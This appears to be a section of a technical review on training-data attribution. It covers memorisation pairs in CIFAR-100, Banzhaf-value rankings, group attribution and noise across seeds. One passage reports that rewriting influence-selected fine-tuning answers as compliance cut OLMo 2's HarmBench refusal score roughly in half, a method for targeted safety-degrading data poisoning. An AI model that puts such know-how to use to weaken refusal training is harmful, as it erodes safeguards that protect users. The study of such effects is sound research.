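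Defining the target of attribution requires choices beyond how to treat seeds. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define influence by the behaviour measured, the change made to the example, and the training that follows the change, averaging over any randomness in that training. To show that each choice matters, they used a simple clothing-image classifier whose loss has a single minimum, so different seeds could not cause disagreement.

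The exact rankings of training examples still differed between effects on the query's loss and effects on its logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. Deleting examples also gave a different order from increasing their weight. The effects of one training step were almost uncorrelated with those the influence function describes, in which the model settles at a new minimum. Two methods can therefore disagree about an example even when each measures its own target correctly.

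When Li and colleagues held the target fixed, the remaining disagreement was estimation error. This error grew with the size of the change to the model, as expected of first-order estimates.

### Single examples with large effects

Some examples matter a great deal on their own. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) define influence as the change a training example makes to the probability, over random training runs, that a model classifies a test image correctly. This is mean influence with accuracy as the measurement. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, each on a random 70% of the training images. For every training image, they compared the models trained on it with those trained without it. They did the same with 4,000 models on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet.

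They then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which including the training image raised the model's probability of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15. Including the training image also had to raise the probability of classifying that image itself correctly by at least 0.25, which they treat as a sign that the model had memorised its label.

| Dataset | Strong pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
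|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Noise can't explain these pairs, because with 4,000 models the standard error of an estimated influence is at most about 0.017, so the 0.15 threshold is almost nine standard errors from zero. When Feldman and Zhang made the CIFAR-100 selection twice, with 2,000 models each time, they found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other. Most of the mismatches are probably pairs near the threshold.

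They also checked the CIFAR-100 pairs by retraining. Removing all the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, averaged over 100 new models. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 percentage points, and these test images accounted for 2.38 of them, so the removal had little effect on the other 9,112. The experiment removed many training images at once, but most of the affected test images depended strongly on only one of them.

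This is the best evidence that attribution to single examples can work, but it covers a small minority of examples. Only about one in 5,000 same-class pairs in CIFAR-100 passed the thresholds. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. *STRIDE* (2026) likewise reports that a small fraction of the training examples accounts for most of the influence in several datasets.

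The results also suggest that Nguyen and colleagues' criterion is too strict. Suppose a training image raises the probability of a correct answer from 45% to 60%. The difference between one run with the image and an independent run without it has a standard deviation of 0.70, more than four times the average effect. A rule that the effect must exceed the noise would reject this pair, although a few thousand runs can establish the effect with little doubt. The rule suits someone who will see only one retrained model, but for estimating the average effect of the data, it is better to compare the effect with its standard error.

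Finding the strong pairs still takes a lot of computation. Feldman and Zhang tried training the network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. This version found 38 memorised training images in CIFAR-100, whereas full retraining found 18,099. It also produced 457 supposedly strong pairs, but in most of them the two images did not look alike.

### A ranking that resists noise

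For the many examples with weak effects, even the ranking may be unstable. Wang and Jia (2022) studied this in *Data Banzhaf* for data valuation, which scores examples by how much they improve a model's overall accuracy. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them with wrong labels, under five training seeds. Rankings by leave-one-out effects had an average correlation of 0.001 between seeds. The Shapley value, a popular alternative from game theory that averages an example's effect over training subsets of all sizes, did little better at 0.038.

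The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, reached 0.856. If $U(S)$ is the accuracy after training on a subset $S$, the value of an example $z$ in a dataset of $n$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus z} \big[U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S)\big].$$

Every subset counts equally, and most contain about half the data, so the result is close to the average effect of adding $z$ to a random half. One can estimate it the same way Feldman and Zhang estimate influence, but with smaller subsets.

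Wang and Jia prove that, among a broad class of such averages, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest disturbance to the accuracies before the ranking of two clearly different examples can reverse. The tolerated disturbance grows in proportion to $2^{n/2}$, while for leave-one-out effects it doesn't grow with $n$. But the theorem adds up the disturbance over all $2^n$ subsets, and ordinary noise added up in this way also grows in proportion to $2^{n/2}$. The guarantee therefore holds only if the typical noise in one accuracy is below a fixed fraction of the difference between the two examples, so it doesn't cover two images whose effects are a hundredth of the noise.

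The correlation of 0.856 is also limited because it reflects only variation from training randomness. If an image happened to be in subsets where the other images were unusually good, it would rank too high under every seed, and the rankings would still agree.

The stable ranking was only moderately useful. Wang and Jia gave 10% of the training examples wrong labels, then flagged the 10% of all examples with the lowest values. On CIFAR-10, this found 22% of the wrong labels with the Banzhaf value, 15% with the Shapley value and 9% with leave-one-out effects. Random flagging would find 10%. The Shapley value did better than the Banzhaf value on four of the 13 datasets they tested.

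### Good places to intervene, poor predictions of removal

A ranking can also be useful when the estimate behind it is wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* describes experiments on four open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers used influence functions to find fine-tuning examples that should make a model more or less likely to decline questions it can't answer. They took the 2.5% of examples at each end of the ranking, deleted them or doubled their weight, and fine-tuned again with the data in the same order.

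The effects were weak and inconsistent, often no better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Trying other weights revealed no regular relationship between weight and effect. But rewriting the answers to the selected questions changed the models in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting the answers to random questions did.

A second experiment, with the 7-billion-weight model OLMo 2, measured refusal of harmful requests. The table gives scores on the HarmBench test, where higher means safer. The model scored 0.841 after unmodified fine-tuning.

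| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite answers as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite answers as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting examples from opposite ends of the ranking gave the same score. Doubling the weight of examples expected to weaken refusal gave a higher score than doubling the weight of those expected to strengthen it. But when the new answers complied with the requests, the examples selected by influence functions did far more damage than random ones.

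The scores seem to find examples related to a behaviour without predicting the effect of removing them. One reason may be that the model can learn the same behaviour from the remaining 97.5% of the data. Another may be that the scores concern the probability of particular written responses, while the tests measure how often a model declines. The experiments removed sets of examples, so they don't measure the effect of any single example. But if removing 2.5% of the data, chosen by score, has no consistent effect, a high score is weak evidence that removing one of those examples would matter.

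### The retreat to groups

Grouping examples helps most when they all shift the loss in the same direction. If 100 CIFAR-10 images each shift a query loss in the same direction by 0.5% of the standard deviation between seeds, their joint effect is half a standard deviation. Detecting it takes 67 runs on each side, compared with 670,000 for a single image. If their directions are random, the joint effect is typically only 5% of a standard deviation, and detecting it takes 6,700 runs on each side.

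In practice, the gain in stability from adding up scores can be small. *From Behavior to Provenance* records which mechanisms generated each of its 5,000 synthetic tasks. Adding up influence scores by mechanism raised their stability from 0.85 to 0.91, though the paper's introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86. The gains for TracIn, TRAK and representation similarity were between 0.02 and 0.06. These figures measure the stability of the scores, not of retraining effects.

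Grouping by source also discards information about which tasks matter within a group. Among tasks that contained a deliberately misleading pattern, removing those with the highest individual scores lowered performance on a related test by 0.043, while removing random ones lowered it by 0.016.

Evidence from image generation is less favourable to group attribution. In *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026) sorted 28,000 pictures of celebrities into 12 clusters by visual similarity and retrained an image generator without each cluster, using five seeds. For each of 512 generated faces, they identified the cluster whose removal changed the face most. This cluster was the same for two seeds only 25% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and the correlation between the two seeds' full rankings of the clusters was about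 0.15. The noise remained large even though the clusters averaged more than 2,000 pictures.

The measurement may be part of the problem. Briq and colleagues measured the distance between the generator's outputs before and after removing a cluster, and a new seed alone can make that distance positive. Over five seeds, removing a randomly chosen cluster moved the output by an average of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the most influential cluster. Much of the distance therefore probably depends little on which cluster was removed.

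The best attribution method, which compares the generated face with the centre of each cluster, identified the most influential cluster 32% of the time when the reference was one seed and 52% when it was the average of five. Its rank correlation with the reference rose from 0.22 to 0.37. If two seeds correlate at 0.15, one seed's ranking should correlate at about 0.39 with the ranking by true average effects, and the five-seed average at about 0.68. Dividing the method's correlations by these figures gives an estimated correlation with the true ranking of about 0.55 in both tests, so the method's scores rose only because the reference was better.

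### Problems that every definition leaves

Redefining attribution can't increase the average effect of removing an example, though it can make a small effect easier to describe. When removing a typical CIFAR-10 image raises the average loss on a query, a model retrained without that image under a new seed has a higher loss than the original model only about 50.1% of the time.

Single scores also need not add up to the effect of a group, as the earlier case of two identical examples showed, and other definitions don't solve this. Suppose either of two identical images is enough to raise the probability of a correct answer by 0.8, so that each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. With Feldman and Zhang's subsets, each gets a score of 0.24, because the other copy is missing 30% of the time. The Banzhaf and Shapley values give each 0.4. These add up to 0.8, but deleting only one image still causes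 no drop. No single score per image can both equal the effect of deleting one copy (zero) and add up to the effect of deleting both (0.8).

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, removing the top 5% of tasks lowered average performance by 0.013 and removing the top 10% lowered it by 0.012, so removing the second 5% had no visible additional effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* reports that, on six combinations of dataset and model, a method that includes interactions between examples predicts the effects of removing groups much better. The method gives up the idea that a list of scores for single examples is enough.

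Finally, an average effect doesn't explain one model's output, because it compares groups of runs and doesn't match each run with the example to its counterpart without it. Suppose 72% of models classify a test image correctly when a certain training image is present and 45% do when it is absent, which is close to the averages for the affected images in CIFAR-100. If a deployed model trained with that training image classifies the test image correctly, the probability that the same run would have been wrong without it could be anything from 37% to 76%.
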